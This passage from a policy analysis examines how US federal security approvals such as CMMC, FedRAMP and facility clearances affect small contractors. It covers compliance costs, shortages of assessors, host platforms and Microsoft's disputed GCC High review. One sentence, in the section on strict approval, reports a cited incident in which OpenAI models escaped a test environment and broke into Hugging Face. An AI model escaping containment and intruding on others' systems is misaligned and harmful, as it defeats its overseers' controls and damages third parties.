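The estimates differ mainly because the department assumed that a company already met the standard, as its contracts required, and left out the cost of new systems, security staff and repairs to a weak network. If both figures are roughly right for the same firm, the assessor's fee is about 5 percent of the total, and the whole assessment about 17 percent. The suspension saves that firm at most $102,000, and probably less, because a careful self-assessment also takes staff time. If the firm handles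 CUI, it must still pay the rest of the total.

Contractors' comments support the same conclusion. The department's summaries covered 997 responses to its request for comments, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relays reporting by Federal News Network. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to assessors' fees. The department therefore had good reason to worry about small firms, but the requirement it suspended accounts for one of the smaller parts of their costs.

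A company with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge the government for some of the expense, while one with a fixed-price contract has to build it into its bid. An incumbent that expects $20 million in defense sales over three years could recover $102,000 by raising its prices about 0.5 percent. A newcomer bidding for a single $1 million contract would have to add about 10 percent and find the money before it knew whether it had won.

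CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans that small contractors could repay through their contract rates. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. Loans would help with cash flow but leave a losing bidder in debt, so grants are more useful to a firm seeking its first contract.

### Too few assessors

Even firms that could afford an outside assessment might have struggled to get one. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed a Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that officials cited a total of more than 100,000 contractors when they announced the suspension.

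Once the program was fully running, certifying 80,000 companies every three years would require about 26,700 assessments a year. Each of the 92 organizations would have to complete about 290, more than one every working day. The phased schedule would have spread out the early demand and given the industry time to grow. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors and urged it to address outside factors that could delay the program.

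A shortage of assessors would probably have hurt newcomers most. Busy assessors have reason to favor large, well-prepared clients, and a company without a certificate can't win the contract that would pay for one. The department could have waived the requirement for urgent contracts, but GAO warned that relying on waivers would undermine the program's purpose, according to CSIS.

### What may replace Phase II

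The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, DefenseScoop reported. More than half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies that want to avoid an assessment are more likely to write in favor of suspending it, so that majority is weak evidence of whether the assessments were worthwhile. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argued that self-assessment had already failed and that nothing could replace outside verification. Its assessors lose business during the suspension, but the inspector general's findings support its argument.

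Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. The options Hive Systems lists include clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower version of Phase II. None had official approval, and the department had set no new date. Credit for other frameworks could help a cloud company that already has FedRAMP evidence, but only where its office systems and product share controls.

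The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. FedRAMP has moved in the same direction with 20x. The uncertainty burdens small firms, because an assessment they buy now may not match the rules that return.

### How requirements reach subcontractors

A subcontractor's obligations are supposed to depend on the information it receives. Suppose the spare-parts company hires a small design firm. If the firm sees only ordinary contract information, Level 1 is enough. If it receives the export-controlled drawings, it needs Level 2. If it needs the Secret list, the company must give it a DD Form 254, and the firm needs a facility clearance.

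CSIS reports that prime contractors have increasingly required Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case the primes need to share some later. This reduces the prime's risk of sending CUI to a firm that can't protect it, but the subcontractor pays for meeting the requirement. The Defense Department had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, so its estimate of the burden on them may be too low.

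A prime can reduce the burden by sending subcontractors less CUI. If the design firm needs only the outer dimensions of a part, the prime could remove the controlled details from the drawing, provided it has the authority to do so. Clearer marking would also help, because a prime that can't tell which information is CUI will tend to treat all of it as CUI.

### The approvals side by side

The spare-parts company would not need every approval in this table. It could serve the Air Force at IL6 without a SCIF, for example.

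| Approval | Who starts it | Who pays | What others can reuse | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | The provider under 20x; the provider and a sponsoring agency under Rev5 | Mostly the provider | Other agencies can use the evidence for their own ATOs | As long as the provider keeps up monitoring and assessments; Class A has deadlines for moving up |
| ATO | The agency that will use the service | The agency, with help from the provider | Other offices can use the evidence but make their own decisions | As long as the agency accepts the risk, or until a date it sets |
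| Defense provisional authorization | Traditionally a defense office that wants the service | Mostly the provider | Other defense offices can rely on it for their own ATOs | On terms DISA sets, with continued monitoring |
| Facility clearance | A government contracting office or cleared contractor | The government pays for investigations; the company pays its own costs | Other agencies should accept it without repeating the process | Until DCSA ends or revokes it |
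| Approval to store classified material | The company, based on a government requirement | The company | Other contracts may use the same storage if it meets their requirements | While the company keeps its clearance, its safeguards and a need to hold the material |
| SCIF accreditation | A government customer with a need for the room | Usually the company or its landlord | Other programs can share the room with approval | While the need continues and the room passes inspections |
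| CMMC Level 1 self-assessment | The company | The company | It can support other contracts that use the same systems | One year |
| CMMC Level 2 self-assessment | The company | The company, which may recover some costs through its contracts | It can support other contracts that use the same systems | Three years, with a yearly affirmation |

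## Selling through a company that is already approved

A small firm can skip part of the approval process by selling through a company that has already completed it. The firm can run its software on a host platform, an approved cloud environment that several companies' products share. It can sell through a reseller or work as a subcontractor. An AI developer can offer its model through a large cloud provider. None of these routes gives the firm its own facility clearance, though a subcontract can lead to one.

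| Route | What the firm can share | What it still needs | Who deals with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host platform | Security controls, monitoring and sometimes the host's sponsor | A secure application and an ATO from each agency | Usually the firm, though the host may hold the FedRAMP listing |
| Large cloud provider | The cloud service's certification, if it covers the model | An agreement with the cloud provider | Mostly the cloud provider |
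| Reseller | Government contracts and sales staff | All its own security approvals | The reseller, with help from the firm |
| Subcontract | The prime contractor's contract and sometimes its secure rooms | A clearance if its staff see classified information, and CMMC if it handles CUI | The prime contractor |

Several leading AI companies offer their models through large cloud providers, which run the models within services that agencies may already use. A developer that does this avoids most of the FedRAMP work but loses much of its contact with the agency. The provider also decides which models to offer, and may also sell its own.

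### Resellers and prime contractors

Resellers hold contracts that let agencies order many companies' products, so a small software maker doesn't have to win a government contract itself. One reseller can cover much of the market. Carahsoft supports hundreds of FedRAMP-authorized services, according to its *FedRAMP Buyer's Guide for Government* (2025).

The General Services Administration is questioning what value resellers add. In January 2026 it asked the industry to explain resellers' markups and raised the possibility of new controls on markups above a set percentage, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Industry Input On “Value Added” By IT Resellers* (2026). It also wants to buy more technology directly from manufacturers. In the same month, the Army expanded a contract with a Salesforce subsidiary from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion, which will probably leave less work for Salesforce's resellers,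 according to Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026).

Direct buying suits a company like Salesforce, which can afford its own federal sales team. A ten-person software firm may only be able to reach agencies through a reseller, so it could lose sales even if direct buying saves the government money overall. The university white paper *The Evolving Role of VARs and Resellers in the Federal IT Enterprise* (2026) predicts that resellers will earn less if they only process orders and become more important if they also integrate and secure products.

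A subcontractor gives up more control, because the prime contractor holds the contract, talks to the agency and decides how much work to pass on. In return, the subcontractor may be able to use the prime's secure rooms. It can sometimes avoid needing a clearance by delivering unclassified software for the prime's cleared staff to install. If it does need a clearance, the prime can sponsor it, though Astafan and colleagues questioned whether the government should leave that responsibility to for-profit companies.

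### How a host shares its security controls

A host puts its environment through a FedRAMP review. Firms that run software there, called tenants, rely on the results instead of proving the same safeguards again, a practice known as inheriting controls. Three companies typically divide the work.

| Layer | Examples of duties | Responsible company |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Guarding the data center, preventing fires, keeping customers' systems apart | Large cloud provider |
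| Platform | Patching operating systems, managing encryption, collecting logs | Host |
| Application | Writing secure code, controlling users' access, protecting data | Tenant |

Some duties fall to both host and tenant. To detect attacks, for example, the host might watch network traffic while the tenant watches for suspicious logins to its application. A document called a customer responsibility matrix records who does what. Second Front, which runs the host platform Game Warden, warns that a vague matrix can lead each side to assume the other has covered a control, and the assessor then finds that neither can prove the control is in place.

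Second Front estimates that a firm building directly on a large cloud inherits about 20 percent of the required controls. On its Game Warden platform, the firm inherits about 60 percent if it seeks its own approval and about 80 percent if it works under Second Front's. These are the seller's own estimates, and they count every control equally, although fixing insecure code can cost more than dozens of simpler controls combined.

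A firm can't inherit a higher level of security than its host platform has. If a firm on a Class C platform wins a contract that requires Class D, it has to move to another platform and repeat its assessment. Defense work adds conditions that a civilian certification doesn't cover. IL4, for instance, allows only US persons to access and support the system.

### Whether a tenant still needs a sponsor and an ATO

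Second Front's *2F Game Warden for FedRAMP Solution Brief* (2026) offers firms three options:

- A firm can run under Second Front's own authorization, with no sponsor of its own.
- It can use the platform but get its own authorization and Marketplace listing, for which Second Front says it needs a sponsor.
- It can show that it meets FedRAMP's security requirements without a formal government review. This doesn't give it FedRAMP approval.

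Knox Systems, a rival host, disputes the first option. In *Knox vs. Second Front*, it claims that under FedRAMP's rules Second Front's customers still need their own sponsor and ATO, while Knox's customers need neither.

Neither host can make the decision for an agency, which must still issue its own ATO. FedRAMP (2026) published draft rules in May that require the agency to base that decision on the existing FedRAMP package, which can save a lot of work. Knox Systems' *The Knox portfolio* advertises the "inheritance of 16 ATOs", but those ATOs don't oblige another agency to issue one.

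### What hosts claim about speed and price

In June 2026, Vannevar, which makes AI software for national security work, announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorization through Knox "within months" (Edwards, 2026, *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*). Knox's High platform had been certified only 85 days earlier, on March 30. Edwards gives no price or starting date, so the case shows that the route can be quick but not how much time or money it saved.

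The Federal Emergency Management Agency had authorized that platform, but in May 2026 FedRAMP recorded no reuse by other agencies. ExecutiveBiz reported that Knox built the platform separately from its older Moderate one. Most of the 16 ATOs that Knox advertises therefore probably belong to the older platform. A tenant should ask which agencies have approved the exact platform it would use.

Other success stories are also hard to interpret. Knox Systems says the software company Celonis got its authorization through Knox in under 90 days, after spending more than two and a half years on the traditional process. But some of that earlier work probably helped it move faster.

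AWS reports that OpsLab, a Second Front customer, estimated that reaching IL5 alone would cost $1 million and take up to two years. OpsLab's founder said that getting the software into use quickly mattered more than the money. Second Front's brochure puts the typical cost of FedRAMP at more than $3 million.

Knox Systems' *6 Second Front Alternatives for FedRAMP and DoD Compliance* (2026) gives a price of about $500,000 per application and claims a saving of about 90 percent. The 90 percent figure holds only if the firm would otherwise spend $5 million, the top of the range Knox quotes for the traditional process. Compared with the $1.55 million average in GAO's sample, the saving is about 68 percent.

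Palantir's FedStart works in much the same way, but its price is private. AWS Marketplace's *Palantir FedStart* lists a placeholder price of one dollar a month, and a summary on the page says fees rise with use. Palantir handles monitoring and much of the compliance work, and says the service can cut the wait for an ATO from years to months or even weeks. Tenants have to package their software in containers, standard bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Game Warden also requires this, according to Knox, which says its own platform does not. A firm with an older product may therefore have to rebuild it before using some hosts.

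### When owning becomes cheaper than renting

A firm that expects to stay in the federal market may eventually save money by getting its own approval. Let F be the upfront cost of that approval and M its yearly upkeep. Let f be the cost of moving onto a host, and R the yearly cost of staying there, including the tenant's own security work. The host also lets the firm start selling d years earlier. During that time the firm earns gS − R a year, where S is its yearly federal sales and g its gross margin, as in the earlier break-even formula. Counting from the day the firm's own approval would have arrived, owning becomes cheaper after Y years:

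Y = (F − f + d(gS − R))/(R − M).

The example below keeps the earlier $1.5 million upfront cost and 70 percent gross margin. It assumes the firm sells $2 million a year to agencies, spends $0.3 million moving onto the host, pays the host $0.5 million a year and spends $0.1 million a year on its own share of the security work. The host's fee is based on Knox's price, but Knox doesn't make clear whether its customers pay that amount every year.

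| Yearly upkeep of the firm's own approval | Years until owning is cheaper if the host saves no time | Years if the host saves one year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 3 | 5 |
| $0.5 million | 12 | 20 |
| $1.0 million | Never | Never |

At this size, a firm should probably rent unless it is confident that it can hold down its upkeep costs. Renting also makes it easier to enter the market. In the earlier break-even example, a firm with its own approval needed yearly sales of $1.43 million, or $2.14 million if its chance of approval was one in two. Renting lowers those figures to $1 million and $1.14 million. A firm expecting $500,000 a year in federal sales would still not break even either way.

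The answer changes if the host charges a share of revenue. Suppose it takes 20 percent and the firm's federal sales grow to $10 million. Renting then costs $2.1 million a year, while maintaining its own approval costs $0.5 million. If leaving costs $1.8 million, including $0.3 million to run two environments during the move, the savings cover that in a little over a year. A fast-growing firm should try to negotiate a flat fee or a cap.

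### The cost of leaving a host

A firm that changes platforms typically needs a new authorization package, another independent assessment of its application and new approvals from its agency customers, according to Knox Systems. The move is easier if the firm has its own Marketplace listing. Second Front promises customers full control of their data with "no vendor lock-in", but a customer that can take its data elsewhere doesn't necessarily keep its approval.

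These costs allow a host to raise its price. Suppose the tenant pays a flat $0.5 million a year and plans three years ahead. Getting its own approval would cost $1.8 million plus $0.5 million a year in upkeep, or an average of $1.1 million a year. The host could double its fee to $1 million and the tenant would still not save money by leaving. If a rival host charged $0.5 million a year and moving there cost $0.6 million, the tenant would save money by switching once the fee passed $0.7 million. Competition between hosts therefore limits what tenants pay, even if few of them move.

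### How concentrated the hosts are

Hosts' market shares do not appear to be public. In a March 2026 funding announcement, Knox Systems (2026) called itself and Palantir the only two major operators. Three months later, its comparison page listed several other platforms, including Second Front and two small businesses, FedHIVE and UberEther. Knox reported revenue of more than $15 million for 2025, which equals the fees for about 30 applications at its published price. The market still looks small enough for new hosts to change it.

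The cloud infrastructure beneath these hosts is more concentrated. Knox, Second Front and Palantir all build on large clouds run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Microsoft's venture fund has invested in Knox. The Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee's 2024 draft recommended packages that would let small providers inherit controls directly from those three companies. Small providers would then have less need for a separate host, but they would still depend on the large clouds. One committee member complained that FedRAMP creates "a small circle of premium offerings", because approved providers have to buy from other approved providers.

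A host may also compete with its tenants. Palantir sells AI and data software to the same agencies that FedStart's tenants want as customers. Palantir says it runs outside software in a separate environment, but that this environment relies on management services from its own government cloud. One tenant, Tangram Flex, announced in 2024 that its product could also connect to Palantir's data platform. The connection may simply be useful to customers, and there appears to be no public evidence that Palantir has treated rival tenants unfairly. A tenant could still ask for written limits on how the host may use information about the tenant's customers and sales.

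If a host loses its approval, all its tenants could lose theirs at once. Anitian's *Risks of Relying on Third-Party Hosted Platform as a Service* makes this argument but gives no example, and Anitian sells help to firms that want their own approval. A more predictable risk is the end of existing Rev5 certifications, which Crowell & Moring expects by the end of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026). Hosts with Rev5 certifications, including Knox's High platform, will need to move to 20x, which is not yet open at Class D. A firm signing a long contract should ask who pays if the host misses the deadline.

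The 20x path could also give tenants a better alternative to their hosts, since they can now seek their own Class B or C certification without a sponsor. If it cut the upfront cost in the example from $1.5 million to $0.5 million without raising upkeep, the tenant would save money by leaving once the host's fee rose above about $0.67 million, instead of $1 million.

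## Judging the approvals: which firms they exclude and what security they provide

An approval requirement is worth having if the security it adds outweighs the competition it removes. Both are hard to measure because firms that give up and attacks that fail leave few records. The evidence consists mainly of interviews, government audits, counts of approved firms, a journalistic investigation and a strong study of a related question.

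### Why counts of approved firms mislead

In June 2020, DCSA told a webinar that its clearance program covered 12,000 facilities and that 65 percent of them were small businesses, according to *Roadmap To Getting a Facility Clearance (FCL)*, an account by the Rhode Island industry group SENEDIA. That is about 7,800 facilities, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that clearances keep small firms out.

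But the figure covers only firms that obtained clearances, so it doesn't show how many small firms the process kept out. If 100 firms hold clearances and 65 of them are small, the small-firm share is 65 percent whether the process kept out five of 70 small firms that were willing and able to do classified work, or 585 of 650. FedRAMP's 2018 count, in which more than 30 percent of providers were small businesses, has the same weakness.

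The DCSA figure also counts facilities instead of companies. A large contractor can have many cleared sites, while a small firm often has one. If about 10,000 companies held the 12,000 facilities and each small firm had a single site, small firms would make up 78 percent of cleared companies. Even that share would be hard to interpret without knowing how many small firms could have done the work.

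The number of small businesses supplying the Defense Department fell over the 2010s, but this does not show that security requirements were the cause. The government created the present clearance program in 1993, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), so the program's existence alone cannot explain a decline that came much later. Many defense contracts involve nothing classified. Mergers, larger contracts and better opportunities in commercial markets could have reduced the number of small suppliers. A firm that outgrows the official definition of "small" also leaves the count, even if it sells more to the military than before.

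Clearances could still have contributed if they became harder to get. In 2020, a facility clearance took 180 days on average, according to DCSA's *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (2020). Clearing an individual took 56 days for Secret and 80 for Top Secret. By early 2026, the figures for individual contractors were 156 and 227 days, nearly three times as long, although DCSA may have calculated them differently. Repeating the 2020 count of small cleared firms with the same method would help show whether the longer wait drove them away.

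Counting small firms can also hide a shortage of new ones. Small firms receive about a third of the Defense Department's research and development money, but some of them have depended on government research awards for years. The department is mainly concerned that too few new firms bring it advanced technology.

### Evidence from Air Force competitions

Some of the best evidence on how to bring in new firms comes from an Air Force program that gives small companies early research contracts. The Air Force traditionally asked for a specific technology, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches.

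Winners of a competition usually do better afterward than losers, but they may have been better firms to begin with. To account for this, the study compared firms that barely won with firms that barely lost, a method called regression discontinuity. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many firms won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so any later difference between them probably comes from the award. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

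Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a Defense Department contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points. That is a large effect, since only about one firm in six in the sample got such a contract. The researchers caution that the estimate is imprecise, although it held up in many alternative tests. The initial open award was worth only about $50,000. Conventional awards were worth three times as much but did not increase a firm's chance of getting other defense contracts, though they may have made firms more likely to win further awards from the same program.

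The open competitions attracted different firms, including more that already had venture capital, which could have explained the result. To check, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later entered an open one. Among these firms, an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. The Air Force therefore seems to have gained from changing what it asked for, as well as from reaching new applicants. Of the four researchers, Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research.

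The study offers only indirect evidence about security approvals. None of the program's projects were classified, and the researchers did not compare firms that needed a clearance with firms that didn't. They also had no information on companies that never applied. The results suggest that a small first contract can help a newcomer find a government customer, which could then sponsor its clearance. But the contract data did not describe the later work, so it is unclear how much of it was classified.

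The same method could test the effect of sponsorship directly. The Defense Innovation Unit could rank the startups that apply for its temporary clearances, sponsor as many as its budget allows, and follow the firms on both sides of the cutoff for several years. Interviews by MITRE and by Astafan and colleagues explain how the clearance process discourages companies, and this comparison would show how much difference sponsorship makes to the companies that get it.

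### Microsoft's long review

In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP reviewed Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services, including email, that handle sensitive government information. The reporters used internal memos, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

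The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how the services encrypted data as it moved between servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail. Microsoft replied that producing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. One former reviewer said the team never got past the email service.

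Coalfire and Kratos, the independent assessors Microsoft hired, apparently had similar trouble. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos stood by its assessment and said it would never approve a product it could not fully examine. If the reviewer's account is right, the assessors were more candid with FedRAMP in private than in the reports Microsoft paid for.

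In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions. He told Microsoft it would have to start over if it still wanted authorization. Microsoft objected, and so did the Justice Department, which by then depended on the product.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team got through only two of the many services in GCC High. It found fundamental problems, including in how vulnerabilities were scanned for and whether they were fixed on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, after the reviewers concluded that a refusal would affect several agencies already using it. FedRAMP set conditions for continued oversight and attached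 a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the authorization. It said FedRAMP had never sent it the team's critical findings. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, conceded that the diagrams had fallen short but said FedRAMP had no standard for drawing them. His complaint deserves some weight because other providers have told GAO that assessors interpret the rules inconsistently. In its account of the process, Microsoft emphasizes that an accredited assessor verifies a provider's security and that agency officials make the final decision to accept the risk.

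The General Services Administration did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020 and that the program's job is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Eric Mill, a former official at the agency, disagreed. He had helped write the 2024 White House memorandum that called for an expert program able to check providers' security claims.

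This was one unusual case, and ProPublica did not link any breach to the missing diagrams. But the case shows that buyers can learn less from a FedRAMP authorization than they might assume. Justice Department officials learned from earlier ProPublica reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government cloud systems. The security plan for GCC High had not mentioned foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

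### Why a product already in use is hard to refuse

Agencies can use a service under their own ATOs while FedRAMP reviews it, so GCC High spread to other agencies and to defense contractors before the review ended. Some of those contractors worried that they were violating their own contracts by using a service that FedRAMP had not authorized.

Suppose two products each carry an expected security loss to the government of $8 million, and each would save agencies $5 million compared with the next best option. Nobody uses the first product yet, so refusing it leaves the government $3 million better off. Agencies already depend on the second, and replacing it would cost $20 million, so refusing it leaves the government $17 million worse off. An official who only wanted to save public money would refuse the newcomer and approve the established product, although the two are equally risky.

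A company that wins many government users early therefore gains bargaining power over its reviewers. Microsoft could also sustain a dispute of almost five years while it kept selling the product. Virtru, with about 120 employees, found a 20-month process difficult. If reviewers had doubted Virtru's product in the same way, few agencies would have had a reason to defend it.

Officials who approve a product before FedRAMP does also acquire a stake in FedRAMP's decision. Melinda Rogers, who had authorized GCC High for the Justice Department, sided with Microsoft at a meeting with FedRAMP in December 2023. ProPublica noted that without FedRAMP's approval, she would have been the official responsible if hackers had broken in. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and said there was "absolutely no connection" between that and the decisions on GCC High.

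FedRAMP could reduce this advantage by limiting how many agencies may adopt a service before its review is complete, or by setting a firm deadline for the provider to supply missing evidence. A limit would be unfair if the government caused the delay, as it did for many firms in 2024. A limit would work better now that the final review of a Rev5 package takes less than 30 days.

However, FedRAMP sped up its reviews partly by checking less, and people who had worked there told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. At the time of ProPublica's investigation, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget. It now expects agencies to judge the risk themselves, but many lack the staff to do so thoroughly. A quick decision helps a small provider, but an approval helps less if buyers stop trusting it.

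### Agencies that use unapproved services

Nine agencies told OMB that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization in the first quarter of fiscal 2023, according to GAO. They were the Departments of Energy, the Interior, and Health and Human Services, along with NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the National Science Foundation and the General Services Administration, which is FedRAMP's parent agency. Another 14 agencies said they used only authorized services. The figures exclude the Defense Department, which reports its use separately because the data are classified.

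The real number may be higher. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury Department also told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, but neither is among the nine. They may have been describing a different period, or their reports to OMB may have been incomplete. GAO found that OMB had not made sure agencies reported complete and accurate information.

Officials at those two departments said that some of the services met needs specific to the agency and that others were already in use before FedRAMP existed. These reasons again favor existing suppliers, because an agency can keep an old unapproved service while telling a new supplier to get approval first. Such uneven enforcement reduces the security that FedRAMP is supposed to provide and leaves the barrier to newcomers in place.

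GAO had urged OMB in 2019 to monitor agencies and hold them accountable. OMB and the General Services Administration agreed on a process in September 2023 but had not fully implemented it when GAO published its report in January 2024. We cannot say how much risk agencies' use of unapproved services created without knowing how many they used and what information they put into them.

### What DCSA's inspections find

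DCSA is supposed to keep checking companies after it clears them. Defense policy generally calls for a security review every 12 months if a facility is authorized to hold classified material or operates under foreign ownership safeguards, and every 18 months otherwise. In fiscal 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews, although it oversees more than 12,500 facilities. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review and DCSA completed 3,618, about 38 percent. GAO warned that this shortfall puts classified information at risk.

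DCSA therefore scrutinizes companies much more reliably when they enter the program than afterward. By its own 2023 figures, it rejected 70 percent of packages for a first clearance or an upgrade, and a faulty ownership chart can delay a newcomer for months. Yet its annual guidance lists as a key risk facilities cleared for Secret information that have gone more than three years without a review.

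DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. A violation occurs when someone breaks the rules in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Contractors reported most of them, and the typical case was a data spill, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. In September 2025, DCSA also listed 1,032 open vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in contractors' security programs that someone could exploit.

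| Area of weakness | Open vulnerabilities | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Security procedures | 231 | 22.4% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% |
| Deciding who may see classified information | 162 | 15.7% |
| Reporting | 137 | 13.3% |
| Security of information systems | 111 | 10.8% |
| All other areas | 187 | 18.1% |

These totals count every weakness equally, although a missed training session and an exposed computer can carry very different risks. They also depend on how thoroughly DCSA inspects. If contractors have 100 weaknesses and inspectors find 40 percent of them, DCSA records 40. If contractors then reduce the number to 60 but better inspections find 80 percent, DCSA records 48, so the count rises even though security has improved.

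More importantly, the totals leave out the failures the rules prevented. Nobody records it when an employee locks away a document because an inspector might come, or when a foreign agent decides a company is too hard to penetrate. Officials at the DCSA center that oversees about 5,000 lower-risk facilities told GAO they could count their activities but found it difficult to measure the results.

Some evidence indicates that the reviews improve security. DCSA officials said that for every year a review is delayed, they have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. This suggests that weaknesses build up when nobody checks. But DCSA uses risk to decide which facilities to review first, so the facilities that wait longest may differ from the others in ways that affect the comparison. The figure also doesn't show how often a weakness leads to a leak.

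The lack of better data has made it harder for DCSA to hire inspectors. In 2023 it asked the Pentagon for more staff, and its preferred option would have added 436 people. By September 2025, the office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of the proposals. One reason it gave was that the data did not support further action. In August 2026 the Defense Department reported that it had since moved some DCSA employees into industrial security work. It also planned to adjust how often it reviews facilities according to their risk.

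### The case for strict approval

Strict approval could have large benefits, though nobody has measured them well. In 2023, DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information or technology from industry. A company suffers only part of the harm from a successful theft. If a small provider loses the personal records of a million people, most of the harm falls on those people and the government, and the firm may go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone. Companies left to themselves will therefore tend to spend too little on security, and buyers can't easily tell which ones do.

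When 20 agencies rely on the same product, one flaw can expose all of them. FedRAMP is efficient because agencies can reuse the first review of a product, but that reuse is also a reason to do the first review well.

Attacks are also getting faster. On July 23, 2026, Waterman said companies that can't fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies. He cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nextgov, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). FedRAMP expects providers to deal with serious flaws that attackers can reach from the internet within two to four days. Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to do so (SC Media, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*,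 2026).

The older rules are too slow for that. Most Rev5 services scan for vulnerabilities once a month, so a flaw that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. In 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency directed federal agencies to respond to vulnerabilities faster, and FedRAMP then called the monthly process insufficient. FedRAMP had planned to make new rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but decided that this timetable was too slow.

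A deadline for fixing flaws excludes firms for a reason directly related to security, whereas a sponsorship requirement can exclude a secure firm just because it has no government contacts. The deadline will be hard on some small companies, which may have nobody available to repair a flaw over a weekend. Their lack of resources may be a good reason to help them, but it doesn't make their products any safer. Other small companies may find the deadline easier to meet than their larger rivals do. A ten-person firm with one modern product has much less code to check than Microsoft, whose cloud services depend partly on decades-old software.

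Some strict requirements cost almost nothing to meet. In July 2026, FedRAMP emailed providers' security contacts to see whether they would respond. It sent four follow-up messages to those that didn't and asked their agency customers to help reach them. FedRAMP (2026) lists the providers that still had not answered as "pending revocation." They had until August 4 to submit a plan for correcting the problem, or FedRAMP could revoke their certifications. A provider that misses five emails in a week can't be relied on to fix a dangerous flaw in four days. FedRAMP can enforce this requirement firmly without shutting out companies that are short of money, because even the smallest firm can answer its email.

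### The data needed to compare exclusion with security

To measure exclusion, the government would have to count firms before they drop out. Agencies could record the size and age of every company that asks for sponsorship, and what happened to its request. They could also ask companies that considered a contract but didn't bid whether FedRAMP or a clearance was the reason. Comparing the number of bids and the prices on similar contracts with and without the requirement would help show what agencies lose when firms stay away.

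The 20x path can help test whether the sponsorship requirement excludes firms, because it removed the requirement for Classes B and C but not yet for Class D. If small, new providers multiply in the lower classes but not in Class D, the sponsorship requirement was probably keeping many of them out. Researchers would have to allow for the other changes that came with 20x, the differences in Class D products, and the possibility that fewer firms want to sell them.

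Measuring security requires inspections that don't depend on where officials expect trouble. DCSA could choose 400 facilities at random each year and review them thoroughly. If 20 percent had a serious weakness, the true rate across all cleared facilities would very likely be between 16 and 24 percent. Comparing results from year to year would show whether security was improving. FedRAMP could arrange controlled attacks on a random sample of approved services and on comparable commercial products whose owners agreed to take part. It should record how serious each flaw was and how long the provider took to fix it.

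Firms may resist sharing such information. Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* reports that they objected to FedRAMP's plan to collect assessment prices, even though FedRAMP had promised not to share the cost data or the companies' names "unless legally required". An independent statistical office that published only totals might have more success collecting it.

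With better data, officials could compare a requirement's costs and security benefits in dollars. For example, a requirement might cost 300 providers $100,000 each per year and cost agencies another $20 million through weaker competition, for a total of $50 million a year. If a serious breach costs $500 million, the requirement pays for itself only if it prevents at least one such breach every ten years. Officials should make this calculation separately for each requirement, because finding a sponsor, writing a security plan and fixing flaws within four days could differ greatly in the firms they exclude and the breaches they prevent.

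## How AI developers gained and lost government access in 2025 and 2026

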